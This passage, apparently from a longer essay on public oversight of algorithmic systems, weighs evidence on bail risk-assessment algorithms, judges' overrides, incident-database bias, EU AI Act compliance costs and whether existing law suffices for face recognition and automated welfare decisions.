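One test for whether to permit a use is whether the harm would remain if the system made no errors and everyone followed sound rules. It would remain if police recorded the name of everyone at a protest, but not in most of the cases that support the argument for oversight. Robert Dillon went to jail because of a false match and a poor investigation, and Knight Capital lost its money because a technician missed a server. A legislature therefore needs to decide whether to permit a use before anyone designs its supervision, but most uses will pass this test.

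Bans also prevent beneficial uses. A complete ban on live face recognition would have stopped the Metropolitan Police from finding the sex offender who was walking with a six-year-old girl. And somebody still has to look for breaches of a ban, which is difficult when an officer can search for a face on a phone.

### The bail study

The opposite objection starts from how badly people decide without software. The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail in New York City. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law mainly limits the judge to considering the risk that the defendant will not return to court.

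The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from information such as criminal history and the current charge. Comparing it with the judges was difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers used the fact that some judges were more lenient than others and that cases reached them more or less at random.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, treat the ten that the algorithm rates as riskiest as if they had been jailed, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Everyone in both groups was released, so the researchers know how they behaved.

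In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. It could do this while reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, rather than offences such as robbery.

The judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to jail low-risk people accused of something serious. An algorithm trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves, which suggests that much of their error was inconsistency. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) also found inconsistency in Harris County, Texas, where simple formulas could reproduce most bail decisions but judges in some cases treated similar defendants very differently. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan,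 who co-wrote the New York study, have described American criminal justice as "inconsistent in its judgments, mistaken in its predictions, and disparate in its impacts".

### Later evidence on bail algorithms

The New York figures come from simulations, and later work has been less favourable. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes, and found that an algorithm would improve on their decisions in those cases. Whether it should replace judges in every case depended on how much weight one gives to jailing people unnecessarily.

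*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a bail risk-assessment tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the tool's risk assessment and recommendation. The judge then agreed with the recommendation slightly more often, but decided no more accurately. Following the tool alone would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without bail. Among the cases where the judge had not seen the recommendation, it differed from the judge's decision in 284 and was harsher in 195 of those.

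Dane County's tool was a simple points formula, so a better algorithm might still succeed. But the trial shows that a court cannot assume its own software has the advantage researchers found in New York. Someone has to test the software locally, which is a form of oversight.

All these studies also measure success imperfectly. Records of new crimes include only those that police discover, and police look harder in some neighbourhoods than in others. Court attendance is a more reliable measure.

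### Judges who override the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could reject it, which they did in 12 per cent of cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent where it recommended detention.

A judge might override an algorithm only because she prefers to release more people. To separate this preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

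The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of information it ignored, such as a defendant's mental health or money problems. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

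These results depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and on the assumption that judges were trying only to prevent missed hearings and new arrests. The researchers found similar results when they varied the method and the type of misconduct. But the hearings were a poor test of careful review, because judges generally decided beforehand from a written report and the hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. Allegheny County's call screeners, who did better, had much more information.

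### Who should be able to override

The bail research weakens the case for letting every official overrule a well-tested algorithm for any reason. But it can't identify the best judges reliably enough to give that power only to them. The judges averaged about 610 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to rely on. A court could instead limit overrides to reasons that research has found useful, require the judge to write down the reason, and check later whether those overrides helped.

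Public pressure does not seem to improve overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. Judges may worry more about headlines about a defendant they released than about an unnecessary detention that nobody notices.

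The organisation that writes the recommendations also has considerable influence. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges feel safer releasing someone when they can point to the recommendation. Whoever decides which scores produce a recommendation to release therefore needs at least as much supervision as the judge.

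None of this is a reason to remove the power to switch an algorithm off. Even if judges are poor at predicting one defendant's behaviour, a manager with good data can still see that the software has started scoring everyone wrongly. If an algorithm outperforms its users, the organisation should spend less on reviewing individual decisions and more on testing the system.

### Scandals without a denominator

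Defenders of automation also argue that scandals are an unrepresentative sample. Journalists write about the fraud model that ruined families, but seldom about one that worked. Incident databases have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects reported harms, mostly from the news, but doesn't record how often people used the systems without harm.

The number of reports depends on three things:

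reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose a database lists 100 harms one year and 300 two years later. If use grew sixfold and the share of harms reported stayed the same, the harm per use halved. If use stayed the same and the share reported tripled, the number of harms did not change. The total alone is not enough to tell either case from a real increase in danger.

Selection bias can also make harm look more preventable than it is. Lawsuits and inquiries are more likely to succeed when somebody left a written warning, so the best-documented cases will tend to include one. Other failures may have given no warning.

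But missing data can hide harm too, as it did for years with Kimberlee Williams's arrest. Mistakes by clerks and judges also go unrecorded, so nobody has a similar list to compare with an incident database.

Scandals can therefore show how a system fails and whether somebody ignored a warning, but not how often similar systems fail. Some evidence does include an error rate. Michigan's review of fraud findings from MiDAS, for example, found that most of those nobody had checked were wrong. That is unacceptable even if many other systems work well without anyone reporting it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes compulsory reporting of incidents in the public sector, which would be much more useful if agencies also had to report how many decisions each system made.

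### The cost of oversight

The European Commission published an estimate of compliance costs with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. For a high-risk system worth about €170,000, it expected the developer to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and perhaps €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together, these costs come to about 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The Commission expected the deployer to spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

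These figures are rough and predate both the final law and the spread of generative AI. A company without a quality management system would pay much more. A supporting study put the cost of setting one up at €193,000 to €330,000, which could be too much for a small firm.

The €6,000 estimate for deployers is also modest for the work involved. At €40 an hour, it covers 150 hours, enough to investigate 300 decisions for half an hour each. That would pay for a useful sample, but not for careful review of every decision in a busy agency.

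Delaying a useful system for oversight can do more harm than the expense of compliance. Suppose a bail algorithm would spare 200 people a year from unnecessary jail. A three-month trial before launch would leave about 50 of them in jail. But the algorithm might also have a hidden fault that would wrongly jail 1,000 people before anyone noticed. If the trial would certainly reveal the fault, it is worthwhile when the chance of such a fault is above 5 per cent. If the trial would find the fault only half the time, the chance has to be above 10 per cent.

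A small trial in real use can reduce the loss of benefits from delay, because some people benefit while it runs. In courts, that loss may also be smaller than the New York simulations suggest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on real decisions.

### Whether existing law is enough

Some opponents of new rules think existing law already covers these harms. This view has some support from the English legal experts who found liability law flexible enough to deal with accidental harm from AI. The Metropolitan Police's victory supports a similar view of face recognition.

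Existing law has stopped some harmful systems. The Federal Court of Australia ruled against Robodebt under ordinary welfare law, and the Court of Appeal used human rights, data protection and equality law against South Wales Police. But Robodebt had been running for about four years before the court ruled against it. A law that prohibits a harm does not necessarily give anyone the job of looking for it before people get hurt. Even the British government seems to doubt that present law is enough for face recognition, since its policing minister has promised new legislation, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

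Mackenzie-Gray Scott rejects the idea that regulation stifles innovation, and cites a YouGov poll in which 87 per cent of people supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. The poll shows that the public wants such a law, but it doesn't measure the law's drawbacks. The GDPR's effect on websites' suppliers suggests that these drawbacks can be real, at least for a while.

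### Facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could measure whether people avoid protests where police use face recognition. The evidence for that now comes partly from campaigners such as Carlo, who says she stays away. Police could compare similar areas with and without cameras to estimate how many arrests they would have made anyway. A court can run a trial like Dane County's to find out whether its algorithm helps.

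Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Two people could agree that cameras at protests lead to 20 extra arrests a year and deter 5,000 people from attending, and still disagree about whether to allow the cameras. Some people think a defendant is owed a hearing before a person who can be persuaded, even if an algorithm would make slightly fewer mistakes.

The claim that no oversight of a crowd-scanning system could be trusted is partly factual, because it depends on how often governments break their own rules. It also depends on how much risk of abuse people should have to accept, which no study can determine.

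In the New York bail study, the same algorithm could reduce missed court dates or the number of people in jail, depending on where someone set the threshold for release. Setting that threshold is a choice about values, though it can easily look like a technical one. Accuracy cannot determine how many missed hearings are worth one person's freedom before trial. A legislature should make that decision in public, rather than leaving it to the company that supplies the software.
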